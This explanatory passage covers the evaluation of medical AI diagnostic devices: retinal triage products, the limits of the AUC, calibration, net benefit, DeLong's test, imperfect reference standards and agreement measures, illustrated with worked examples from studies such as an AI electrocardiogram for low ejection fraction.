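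Several of these authors also worked on the study they offer as an example, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025). Eight of the 25 companies they invited took part. (The maker of IDx-DR did not.) The researchers ran the eight products on images from 201,438 visits to a screening programme in north-east London, with the programme's final human grade as the reference standard. "Referable" disease is disease that the programme would send to a hospital eye service. Four of the products show how much they differed:

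| Product | Referable disease flagged | Visits without referable disease flagged | All visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |

NEC and EyeArt detect almost the same share of referable disease, but human graders have to check 50% more visits with NEC than with EyeArt. Either could look excellent in a separate study that emphasised sensitivity. All eight products flagged at least 95.8% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most severe grade.

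The programme expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for referable disease. At the thresholds used for the main results, only Remidio exceeds both. That doesn't rule out the others, because the programme would use the software for triage. A human would look at everything it flagged, so a false alarm would add to a grader's work rather than send a patient to hospital. The study can help the programme decide which product to buy, but it used stored images and did not measure whether patients kept their sight.

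### Cost and delay

Advocates of outcome evidence acknowledge that trials are expensive. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues explain why trials of tests need so many people. If 20% of participants have the disease and the new test's sensitivity is 20 percentage points higher, only 4% of participants have disease that the new test would detect and the old one would miss. Nearly everyone else would get the same result from either test, so they can't show any difference in outcome that comes from accuracy.

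One cheaper option is to measure treatment decisions. Mallett, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, describe doing this within three accuracy trials. For instance, doctors could write down a treatment plan before and after seeing the device's result. This would have revealed the surgeons' distrust of PET scans without the wait for mortality data. However, a device that sends healthy people for unnecessary scans also changes treatment decisions. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* advises researchers to specify which changes they expect to benefit patients.

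Abulibdeh and colleagues propose spreading the testing over three stages. Before clearance, the maker would test the device on varied existing data. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in real clinics. A trial of at least 2,000 patients would follow clearance, measuring outcomes such as death or readmission. Their argument for 500 patients is weak because it rests mainly on most existing trials being smaller. A trial with 1,000 people in each arm could detect a fall in bad outcomes from 20% to 15% across the whole arm, but it would be far too small for the earlier stroke example, which needed about 73,000 per arm.

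This proposal is closer to the linked-evidence position than its rhetoric suggests, because it would allow devices onto the market before anyone had measured patient outcomes. Lord and colleagues already want randomised trials for some of the more sensitive tests. James Zou, who co-wrote the 2021 count and develops medical algorithms, said in Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021) that he wants rigorous evaluation "especially for high-risk medical applications" but not overregulation.

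The harder disagreement is over devices whose makers never run the later trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that insurers often pay for FDA-cleared devices regardless of outcome evidence, so a company already selling one has little to gain from a trial that might produce unfavorable results. They want insurers to tie payment to demonstrated benefit.

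## What the AUC tells a clinician and what it leaves out

Outcome trials are rare, so most hospitals have to judge a device by its accuracy study, and the first number they see is often the AUC. The AUC measures how well a device's scores separate people who have the disease from people who don't. It doesn't reflect four other things a clinician needs to know before relying on the device: where the maker set the threshold, how common the disease is, whether the device's risk estimates are correct, and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

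### How to calculate the AUC by hand

Take one person at random from those with the disease and one from those without it. The AUC is the probability that the person with the disease has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Li and Engelhard (2026), in *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)*, give a formula equivalent to

AUC = P(the diseased patient scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal).

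The six patients in the earlier ROC example show how the AUC is calculated. The three with the disease scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three without it scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who has the disease with each who doesn't makes nine pairs. The patients who scored 0.9 and 0.7 rank above all three without the disease, so those six pairs are in the right order. The patient who scored 0.4 ranks above two of the three but below the one who scored 0.6. The device therefore ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, and the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. If the patient who scored 0.3 had scored 0.4 instead, one correct pair would have become a tie, which counts as half, and the AUC would have been 7.5/9, or 0.83.

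This gives the same answer as measuring the area under the curve because the square divides into nine cells, one for each pair. A cell lies under the curve if the diseased patient in that pair has the higher score.

The AUC is also the average sensitivity over all possible false positive rates, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains. That average includes false positive rates of 70% or 80%, at which hardly anyone would use a device.

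### Why it is not the share of patients diagnosed correctly

Many readers mistakenly take an AUC of 0.89 to mean that the device classifies 89% of patients correctly. Some teaching articles encourage this mistake. *Use of ROC curves in clinical and experimental studies* equates an AUC of 0.7 with a 70% likelihood of classifying a case correctly, and the tutorial *Machine learning in medicine* interprets the AUC the same way.

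The AUC is not the share of patients classified correctly. Among the six patients, the best possible threshold classifies five correctly, or 83%, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies only four. Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022) show in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* that when the two groups are the same size, the AUC overstates the share of correct classifications even at the best threshold.

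A device's AUC can differ greatly from its performance at a given threshold. If everyone with the disease scores 0.2, everyone without it scores 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the AUC is a perfect 1 but the device misses every case. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, software that gives every patient the same negative result is right 99% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

The AUC also measures how well a device can tell which of two patients is ill when exactly one of them is, a task doctors never face. They see one patient at a time and have to decide whether to act on the result.

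### Labels such as "excellent"

Researchers often use a word to rate an AUC, but they disagree about which word fits which value. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, quote several published scales. An AUC of 0.65 is "acceptable" on one scale and "poor" on another, while *Use of ROC curves in clinical and experimental studies* calls it "worthless". White and colleagues found no clear origin or scientific basis for the cut-offs. They think people chose 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 because these are round numbers.

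The labels may also distort research. White and colleagues extracted 306,888 AUC figures, including confidence limits, from the abstracts of medical papers. Far more of the estimates fell just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 than a smooth distribution would produce, and too few fell just below. They attribute this to some researchers re-analysing their data, or choosing among several models, until the AUC passes the next round number. The pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which doesn't select papers for impact, so journals' preference for impressive results probably isn't the whole explanation. The pattern doesn't show which individual AUCs are inflated, but it gives readers some reason to be more suspicious of 0.81 than of 0.78.

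Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that no AUC is high enough by itself to make a model useful, because usefulness depends on the harm done by each kind of error. The same software's AUC can also change depending on which patients are compared. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) matched patients who had each finding with patients who did not but had a similar prior risk, and the models' AUCs fell.

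### An AI electrocardiogram for weak hearts

Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested software that looks for a low ejection fraction in an ordinary electrocardiogram. The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber expels with each beat, and the investigators counted 40% or less as low. They collected the records of 16,000 patients from four US institutions outside the Mayo Clinic, where researchers had developed the original algorithm. All the patients had undergone an echocardiogram, the reference standard, within 30 days of the electrocardiogram. (Anumana, the company behind the software, funded the study, and some of the investigators could profit from sales.)

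The software could analyse 13,960 of the recordings. Its AUC was 0.919, which Carter and colleagues call "excellent", with a 95% confidence interval from 0.910 to 0.927. Sensitivity was 84.5% and specificity 83.6%, which corresponds to these counts:

| | Low ejection fraction | Not low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 926 | 2,110 | 3,036 |
| Cleared | 170 | 10,754 | 10,924 |
| Total | 1,096 | 12,864 | 13,960 |

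The software classified 83.7% of these patients correctly. Calling every patient healthy would have been correct for 92.1%, so accuracy isn't a good substitute for the AUC either.

Of the 3,036 people it flagged, 926 had a low ejection fraction, a PPV of 30.5%, so finding one case would take about three echocardiograms. In this study, 7.9% of patients had the condition, and about a quarter had a history of heart failure. In a family practice where only 1% of patients had a low ejection fraction, the AUC would still be 0.919, but the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 5%, and finding one case would take 20 echocardiograms.

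Doctors who use the software see only a positive or negative result, not the score behind that AUC, because the FDA's regulation for this type of device, which also covers Viz HCM, currently restricts the output to categories. Carter and colleagues calculated the AUC from the underlying score and added it to the paper after the fact. The ROC curve for a yes-or-no result has a single corner, and the area under it is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.84 for the result doctors receive.

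The AUC also gives all cases equal weight. The software flagged 92.3% of patients whose ejection fraction was 30% or lower, but only about 77% of those between 30% and 40%. Missing the milder cases is probably less harmful. More than a fifth of the false positives had an ejection fraction just above the cut-off, between 40% and 50%, and some of those patients may have benefited from the echocardiogram.

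#### The recordings it couldn't read

All these figures exclude 2,040 recordings that failed the software's quality checks. When Carter and colleagues counted each of them as an error, sensitivity fell from 84.5% to 76.5% and specificity from 83.6% to 72.7%. The study's target had been a lower confidence limit above 80% for both.

That analysis is deliberately pessimistic. It counts every failed recording as a false negative if the patient has the condition and as a false positive if not, which couldn't happen in a real clinic. If a clinic sent everyone with an unreadable recording for an echocardiogram, sensitivity would be about 86% and specificity 72.7%. If it sent none of them, sensitivity would be 76.5% and specificity about 86%.

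Most of the failures had more to do with the hospitals' machines than with the patients. In 1,719 cases, the machine had recorded the signal with a filter setting that the software couldn't accept. Of the 4,000 records from each institution, 32 failed at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and 1,283 failed at Montefiore in New York. A hospital considering buying the software would learn more from checking its own machines' settings than from the average failure rate of 13%.

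### Two devices with the same AUC

Two ROC curves can enclose the same area and have very different shapes. For example, two devices could each have a curve made of two straight lines. Device A's curve rises to 60% sensitivity at a false positive rate of 5%, then runs to the top right corner. Device B's rises to 95% sensitivity at a false positive rate of 40%, then runs to the same corner. Both devices have an AUC of 0.775.

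| False positive rate | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 12% |
| 20% | 66% | 48% |
| 40% | 75% | 95% |
| 70% | 87% | 98% |

Suppose each maker sets the threshold at the corner of its device's ROC curve, and a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 have the disease. Device A finds 12 of them and flags 49 healthy people. Device B finds 19 and flags 392 healthy people. If the next step is a biopsy, most doctors would choose A. If it is a cheap blood test and the disease is fatal when missed, they would probably choose B.

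Researchers have suggested replacing the AUC with measures that focus on the part of the curve a clinic would use. One such measure, the partial AUC, is the area under the curve over a limited range, such as false positive rates from 0 to 20%. Over that range, device A's average sensitivity is 55% and device B's is 24%, so the partial AUC clearly separates the two. *Validation of radiologists' findings by computer-aided detection (CAD) software* used this range for breast ultrasound, on the grounds that screening needs high specificity.

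Van Calster and colleagues object that the limits of the range are arbitrary. The lowest specificity a clinic can tolerate depends on how common the disease is and how many cases the device finds, so nobody can set it without considering both. In the example, a researcher who chose the range from 0 to 20% would in effect have decided in favour of A.

A precision-recall curve plots PPV ("precision") against sensitivity ("recall") at every threshold. Its supporters say that the ordinary AUC is too optimistic when a disease is rare, because a device can have a high AUC even if most of its alarms are false. The area under the AI electrocardiogram's precision-recall curve was 0.575. This is well above chance, because random scores would get about 0.08 on this measure in the same patients, compared with 0.5 on the AUC. The chance level equals the prevalence of the disease, so the same device gets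 different results in clinics with different prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues also object that the precision-recall curve leaves out the people correctly cleared, who matter in medicine because they avoid an unnecessary procedure.

### Calibration

Some devices report a risk, such as "20% chance of cancer", instead of a yes or no. The device is well calibrated if about 20 of every 100 people given that figure have cancer. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but a woman at extremely high risk would then appear to need no treatment.

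The main example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 among 894 women who had surgery. The risks it estimated for these women added up to about 353 cancers, but there were 434, 23% more than predicted. The model ranked the women well but underestimated the risk for many of them.

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration:

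- Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall rate of disease.
- Weak calibration also requires that the risks not be too extreme or too timid on average.
- Moderate calibration means that among people given any particular risk, that share has the disease. Researchers check it with a calibration plot, which sets predicted risks against observed rates.
- Strong calibration requires the same for every combination of patient characteristics, which is unattainable in practice.

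Poor calibration often arises because engineers train a model on equal numbers of people with and without the disease. Chen and colleagues, the FDA statisticians, describe a correction based on Bayes' theorem. Suppose such a model reports a 90% risk, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of the clinic's patients have the disease, the odds shrink to 9 × (2 ÷ 98), about 0.18 to 1, and the true risk is 16%. The correction keeps patients in the same order of risk, so the AUC stays the same.

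A model that is well calibrated for a group can still give an unreliable risk estimate for one patient. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer at each of several sample sizes, varying the method, the definitions and the hospital that supplied the data. The average AUC was 0.92 to 0.93, yet the models often disagreed about the same woman. Even with 10,000 patients in each training set, the middle 95% of the risk estimates for one woman spanned 39 percentage points on average. At a 10% risk threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models would have led to a different decision from the majority. The larger training sets were synthetic and the tumours were often malignant, so the spread may be different for other diseases. Such models can still improve decisions on average, so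 Barreñada and colleagues don't conclude that doctors should abandon them.

### Net benefit

To decide whether a device is worth using, someone has to say how many false alarms are acceptable for each case found. Researchers often avoid the question. *Preoperative Prediction of Intraoperative Transfusion in Pediatric Craniosynostosis Surgery*, for example, used a threshold of 50% because no clinically chosen one was available. A 50% threshold makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. Another popular method is to choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This gives the two measures equal weight, which Van Calster and colleagues say is almost never right in medicine.

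Net benefit includes the trade-off explicitly. It starts from a risk threshold, t, the probability of disease at which a doctor and patient would be just willing to take the next step. Then

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t),

where N is the number of people tested. If t is 10%, the doctor would accept nine unnecessary procedures to find one case, so each false positive counts for one ninth of a true positive.

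For the AI electrocardiogram, with an echocardiogram as the next step and a 10% threshold, the calculation is

926 ÷ 13,960 − (2,110 ÷ 13,960) × 1/9 = 0.066 − 0.017 ≈ 0.05.

This is equivalent to finding about 50 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms at all. Sending nobody for an echocardiogram has a net benefit of zero. Sending everybody finds all the cases, but the unnecessary scans outweigh them: 0.079 − 0.102 = −0.024. So at this threshold the device is better than either policy. (Everyone in the study had in fact had an echocardiogram, so their doctors either accepted more than nine unnecessary scans per case or had other reasons for ordering them.)

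The 10% threshold is only an illustration, and another doctor could reasonably choose a different one. A device with a yes-or-no result is better than scanning nobody if the threshold is below its PPV, here 30.5%, and better than scanning everybody if the threshold is above the risk that remains in people who test negative, here 1.6%. A doctor who would accept 99 unnecessary scans to find one case has a threshold of 1% and should scan everyone.

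Whether the device is worth using also depends on prevalence, which the AUC of 0.919 does not reflect. If 1% of patients have a low ejection fraction and the threshold stays at 10%, the device's net benefit is about −0.01, so scanning nobody would be better than using it.

Net benefit also differs between the two imaginary devices, which both have an AUC of 0.775. At a 10% threshold, it is 0.007 for A and −0.025 for B. At a 1% threshold, B has the higher net benefit, at 0.015 compared with 0.012 for A.

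A net benefit figure means little unless it is compared with the alternatives. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44, but giving all the women the more extensive operation would score 0.43, because almost half of them had cancer. The model adds only this small difference, which is equivalent to avoiding 13 unnecessary extensive operations per 100 women without missing any more cancers.

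People disagree about the threshold, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds. This plot is called a decision curve. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians in different countries led to a range of 5% to 40%, and the model had a higher net benefit than both alternatives throughout that range.

Net benefit is still calculated from accuracy data. It assumes that each true positive leads to the benefit the doctor had in mind when choosing the threshold, and a trial might show that it doesn't.

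### Comparing two AUCs with DeLong's test

The original Mayo Clinic algorithm had an AUC of 0.93, but that was for detecting an ejection fraction of 35% or less in different patients, so the later AUC of 0.919 doesn't show that the software got worse.

If investigators run two tests on the same patients, they can use a method that Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues published in 1988. For each patient, they work out the share of pairs that each test puts in the right order, then take the difference. In this example the new device has the scores from the six-patient example above, and an older instrument has measured the same six people:

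| Patient | New score | Old score | Pairs right, new | Pairs right, old | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Diseased 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |
| Diseased 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| Healthy 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| Healthy 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |
| Healthy 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

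The AUCs are 0.89 and 0.67, a difference of 0.22. To find the standard error of that difference, investigators calculate the variance of the last column separately for the diseased and the healthy patients, which is 0.037 in both groups. They then divide each variance by the number of patients in the group, add the results and take the square root, which gives 0.157. The difference is 1.41 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Six patients are far too few for a reliable test, but the calculation is the same for larger samples.

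Using both tests on the same patients makes the comparison more precise because a patient who is hard to classify with one test is often hard to classify with the other. If the same two AUCs had come from separate groups of six patients, the standard error would have been twice as large.

DeLong's test accounts for random variation in which patients took part, but not in which doctors did. Reader studies, where several doctors interpret the same images, need a method that accounts for both. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, doctors rated their confidence from 1 to 10 with and without the software's help, and the researchers used a program called iMRMC for this analysis. They would conclude that the software helped if the lower confidence limit for the difference in AUC was above zero.

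Comparing AUCs can be unfair when one test gives a score and the other only a yes or no. In the stethoscope study by McDonald and colleagues, the algorithm had an AUC of 0.83, while the doctors' majority verdict would have an AUC of 0.63. But the algorithm's yes-or-no results, at the threshold the investigators chose, have an AUC of 0.77, which is fairer to compare with the doctors' 0.63.

### The case for the AUC and the case against relying on it

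Statisticians who work on medical imaging have good reason to use the AUC, which is meant to separate a real improvement in diagnosis from a change of threshold. A doctor who starts using AI may simply become more willing to call a scan abnormal, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity without making her any better at telling sick people from healthy ones. A maker can usually move a threshold later, but it can't easily fix scores that fail to distinguish the two groups.

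The AUC is also practical for rare diseases. According to FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers software that marks suspicious areas on radiology images, testing in real clinical conditions may be impractical when a disease is so rare that the study would need too many patients. Researchers can instead assemble a set of images in which, say, half show the disease, and estimate the AUC directly from that set. PPV, calibration and net benefit would all need adjusting to the prevalence in practice.

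In *Visceral adipose tissue volume effect in Crohn's disease*, doctors read CT scans of 256 people at full radiation exposure and at 30% of it. At the lower exposure, average sensitivity fell from 89% to 84%, specificity rose from 87% to 90%, and the AUC barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.922. Only the fall in sensitivity was statistically significant. An imaging statistician could say that the doctors could still distinguish people with Crohn's disease from those without it about equally well, but had become slightly more reluctant to diagnose it. A critic would reply that they missed five more of every 100 people with the disease, whatever the reason.

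The criticism is stronger when the scores come from doctors, who don't normally rate their confidence on a scale. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* examined how computer-aided detection affected doctors reading CT scans of the colon. Changes in doctors' AUC did not correlate with changes in the share of patients they diagnosed correctly. Some doctors became more accurate, judged by sensitivity and specificity, while their AUC went down. *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Halligan, Altman and Mallett, 2015) also used data on CT scans of the colon, and proposed net benefit as the alternative to AUC.

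Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUC against the charge that it is misleading for rare diseases, since it was never meant to include the consequences of errors. They recommend reporting it with a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the disease. For devices that report a risk, Chen and colleagues similarly recommend a ROC curve, a calibration plot and a decision curve. The two sides agree more on what to report than on which result should decide whether a device has succeeded.

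These measures can't replace one another because they answer different questions:

| Question | Measure | AI electrocardiogram |
|---|---|---|
| Do people with the disease tend to score higher? | AUC | 0.919 |
| How many people with the disease does it flag? | Sensitivity | 84.5% |
| How many people without it does it clear? | Specificity | 83.6% |
| How likely is a flagged person to have the disease? | PPV | 30.5%, or 5% at 1% prevalence |
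| Are the stated risks correct? | Calibration | Does not apply, as doctors see no risk |
| Is using it better than scanning everyone or no one? | Net benefit | Yes, at thresholds from 1.6% to 30.5% in these patients |

How much the AUC matters depends on what the device shows the clinician. If it displays a score and lets each clinic choose its own threshold, the AUC is useful to the clinic, though the clinic also needs to know whether the scores are calibrated. If the maker has fixed the threshold, as with the AI electrocardiogram, the AUC mainly helps engineers judge whether a different threshold might work better. Carter and colleagues based their main analysis on sensitivity and specificity, which was the right choice for a device that gives only a yes or no.

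## Whether the conventional instrument is a sound yardstick

Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC all depend on the reference standard to sort patients into those with and without the disease. If the standard misclassifies a patient, the study counts a correct device result as an error. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) note in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions have no single error-free test.

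### How a perfect device can look mediocre

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a new device classifies all of them correctly. Investigators use a conventional instrument with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% as the reference standard. The instrument detects 180 of the 200 patients with the disease and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 without it.

| | Instrument positive | Instrument negative | Total |
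|---|---|---|---|
| Device positive | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Device negative | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The investigators would calculate the device's sensitivity as 180 ÷ 220, or 82%, and its specificity as 760 ÷ 780, or 97%. They would count the 20 sick people whom only the device found as false alarms, and the 40 healthy people it correctly cleared as missed cases.

The distortion of sensitivity gets worse as the disease gets rarer, because false alarms make up more of the instrument's positive results. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the instrument would flag 18 of them and 49 healthy people. The perfect device would then appear to have a sensitivity of 18 ÷ 67, or 27%. This is one reason an AI stethoscope's sensitivity can change with the reference standard investigators choose.

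Even a good reference standard can give a misleading result if investigators use it too long before or after the test they are evaluating. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, advise doing both tests together or within a short period, in case the patient's condition changes. The acceptable interval depends on the disease. An irregular heartbeat can come and go within an hour, while HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar over two or three months, will probably not change much in a week.

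### When the device makes the same mistakes

An imperfect reference standard can also flatter a device. If the device and the instrument are wrong about the same patient, the study counts the device as right. The following devices all face the same instrument and the same 1,000 patients:

| Device | True sensitivity and specificity | Apparent sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100%, 100% | 82%, 97% |
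| As accurate as the instrument, with unrelated errors | 90%, 95% | 75%, 93% |
| As accurate as the instrument, with three-quarters of its errors in common | 90%, 95% | 93%, 98% |
| Exact copy of the instrument | 90%, 95% | 100%, 100% |

So a study could rank the perfect device below one that misses a tenth of all cases.

Shared errors are especially likely when engineers train software on the instrument's results, or when both tools use the same signal. For example, murmur-detecting software will tend to miss the same valve disease without an audible murmur as the cardiologists whose judgments it was trained to reproduce. Doctors also disagree about what they hear. When McDonald and colleagues gave two general practitioners recordings from the same 26 patients, the doctors agreed about only 17.

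### Correction formulas and latent class models

If earlier research has established the instrument's error rates, investigators can work backwards to the device's true accuracy. Where C is the instrument's specificity and P is a share of all patients tested,

true sensitivity = [P(both positive) − (1 − C) × P(device positive)] ÷ [P(instrument positive) − (1 − C)].

For the perfect device, this formula gives (0.18 − 0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.22 − 0.05), or 100%, which is correct. But the formula assumes that the two tools' errors are unrelated. For the device that shares three-quarters of the instrument's errors, it gives an impossible sensitivity of 114%. Investigators can see that this figure is wrong, but a smaller overlap in errors would produce a believable figure that was too high. The FDA's statistical guidance accepts estimates without a reference standard only in "rare circumstances", for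 example when earlier studies in similar patients have firmly established the older method's accuracy.

A latent class model doesn't need those error rates in advance. It treats each patient's true condition as unknown and estimates the accuracy of several tests at once from the pattern of their results. Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight patterns. The shares of patients with each pattern add up to 100%, so only seven of the shares are independent. There are also seven unknowns, which are the prevalence of the disease and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The model can estimate all seven if the tests' errors are unrelated. With only two tests, it would have three independent shares for five unknowns and would need outside information.

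The model can also go wrong when two of the three tests tend to fail on the same patients, because it can wrongly treat their agreement as evidence that they are right. Statisticians can build models that allow for shared errors, but the FDA warns that different models may fit the data equally well and give very different answers. It recommends reporting results from a range of models.

The tests also have to detect the same thing. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* lists this among the method's important assumptions. For instance, an antibody test may stay positive after an infection has cleared, while a microscope can only find parasites that are still there.

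### Expert panels and composite standards

Another approach is to combine several sources into a better reference standard. An expert panel can review a patient's symptoms, test results, later course and response to treatment, and decide whether she had the disease. This suits conditions that doctors can only define loosely. But *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that strong personalities can sway a consensus meeting, and that experts often agree poorly. Knowing the device's result may also influence them. That result is easy to hide, but no procedure can make up for patient records that lack the information needed for a diagnosis.

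A composite standard replaces the panel's judgement with a fixed rule, such as "diseased if either of two tests is positive". The rule is consistent, but somebody has to choose it. If two tests each have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and their errors are unrelated, counting patients as diseased when either test is positive gives 96% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Requiring both to be positive gives 64% sensitivity and almost 100% specificity. The measured accuracy of the same device could therefore differ considerably between the two rules.

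The rule for deciding who has the disease should not include the device being tested. In *Evaluation of the recombinant protein Sh-TSP-2 for the serological diagnosis*, researchers studied blood tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Because microscopy misses some infections, they also counted patients with negative microscopy as infected if at least two of the three tests under study were positive. If two of those tests wrongly flagged the same uninfected person, the rule counted both results as correct. The researchers also ran a latent class analysis, which avoids this circularity but adds the assumptions described above.

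The FDA advises manufacturers who construct a reference standard to do so independently of the new device's results, ideally before collecting any samples, and to describe the standard on the label.

*Addressing the need for economic modelling* points out that if a mistake in the standard leads a study to score a correct diagnosis as false, the error also carries over into later estimates of whether the test is worth its cost.

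### Retesting only the disagreements

A cheaper remedy, called discrepant resolution, is to accept the results on which the device and the conventional instrument agree and use a better test to settle the rest. This biases the comparison in the device's favour.

The FDA shows why with its example of 220 people, of whom 51 have the disease. The new test and the old one disagree about nine people. A reference standard sides with the new test in eight of those cases, and the investigators correct the old test's results accordingly:

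| | Old test positive | Old test negative | "Positive" after retesting | "Negative" after retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 40 | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| New test negative | 4 | 171 | 1 | 174 |

The new test now appears to have a sensitivity of 45 ÷ 46, or 98%, but its true sensitivity is 44 ÷ 51, or 86%. It missed seven people with the disease. The old test also missed six of them, so nobody retested those six.

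Retesting only the patients whose results disagree can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. In this example, agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. The FDA notes that even a coin flip would raise agreement, and doing this for the nine patients with conflicting results here would raise it to about 98% on average.

The investigators could fix this by also giving the reference standard to a random sample of the people on whom the tests agreed. If they retested 57 of the 171 patients who were negative on both tests, they would expect to find two of the six hidden cases, and each would count as three in the final calculation. With so few cases, the estimate would be rough. The FDA considers this design workable with the right statistical adjustments, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether it removes enough of the bias.

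### Positive and negative percent agreement

If there is no accepted reference standard and no good way to construct one, the FDA recommends reporting positive and negative percent agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity. A sensitivity of 82% means that the device missed 18% of the sick people, whereas a positive agreement of 82% means only that the device did not flag 18% of the people the conventional instrument flagged. The perfect device in the first example would have that result. According to the FDA, statistics cannot settle whether poor agreement means that the new test is worse or better.

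Patel and Mogg (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Smartphone Camera–Based Atrial Fibrillation Detection Compared With Portable Electrocardiogram*, tested an app that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, by filming the face. They compared it with a Kardia, a portable electrocardiogram, in a single volunteer over 12 days. They planned 36 paired recordings but could use only 23. The app flagged 4 of the 5 recordings that the Kardia classified as atrial fibrillation (80% positive agreement) and cleared 17 of the 18 it classified as normal (94% negative agreement). Patel and Mogg call the two disagreements a false negative and a false positive, which assumes the Kardia was right both times. They say larger studies are needed before clinical use.

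Their overall agreement was 91%, but a test can have high overall agreement and still have low positive agreement. In another FDA example, two tests each agree with an older one on 96.5% of 572 people, but positive agreement is 98% for one and only 68% for the other.

Percent agreement also changes with the mix of patients. When the FDA quadrupled the number of healthy people in its 220-person example without changing how the tests performed, positive agreement fell from 91% to 77%. So a figure that a manufacturer obtained in a specialist clinic may not apply in a family practice.

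### Devices that report a measurement

Some devices report a quantity, such as a haemoglobin level, instead of a yes or no. Manufacturers often cite a high correlation between the device's readings and the conventional instrument's as evidence for the device. Correlation measures how closely the two sets of readings, plotted against each other, follow a straight line. It is perfect for any rising line, even if the readings differ, so a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high correlates perfectly with an accurate one.

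Correlation also depends on who took part. A device with the same errors will show a higher correlation in a group whose true values vary widely than in a group whose true values are similar.

The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman developed a better method, which Chen and colleagues list among the usual ones for continuous outputs. Investigators subtract the instrument's reading from the device's for each patient. The average of these differences is the bias. The limits of agreement are

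mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences,

and should contain about 95% of the differences if these follow a bell curve. Before the study, the investigators decide how large a difference would be acceptable for patients, and then check whether the limits fall inside that tolerance.

For example, a new device and a laboratory might measure haemoglobin in five people, in grams per decilitre:

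| Laboratory | Device | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 10.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| 12.0 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| 14.0 | 15.0 | 1.0 |
| 16.0 | 17.5 | 1.5 |

The correlation is 0.996. The mean difference is 1.3 and the standard deviation 0.27, so the limits of agreement run from about 0.8 to 1.8. If the investigators had set a tolerance of 1 in either direction, the device would fail. However, the maker could subtract 1.3 from every reading, which would bring the limits to about 0.5 either side of zero, and then test the adjusted device on new patients. (Five people are far too few for a real study, because the limits themselves would be very uncertain.)

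A real device was much less consistent. Zuccotti (2026) reports a test of Comestai, an app that estimates haemoglobin from a video of the face. The mean difference from the laboratory was only −0.70, but the typical error (root mean square) was 1.88. These figures imply limits of agreement of roughly −4.1 to +2.7. Removing the bias would still leave errors of up to 3.4 in either direction, enough to make a healthy person look anaemic or an anaemic person look healthy.

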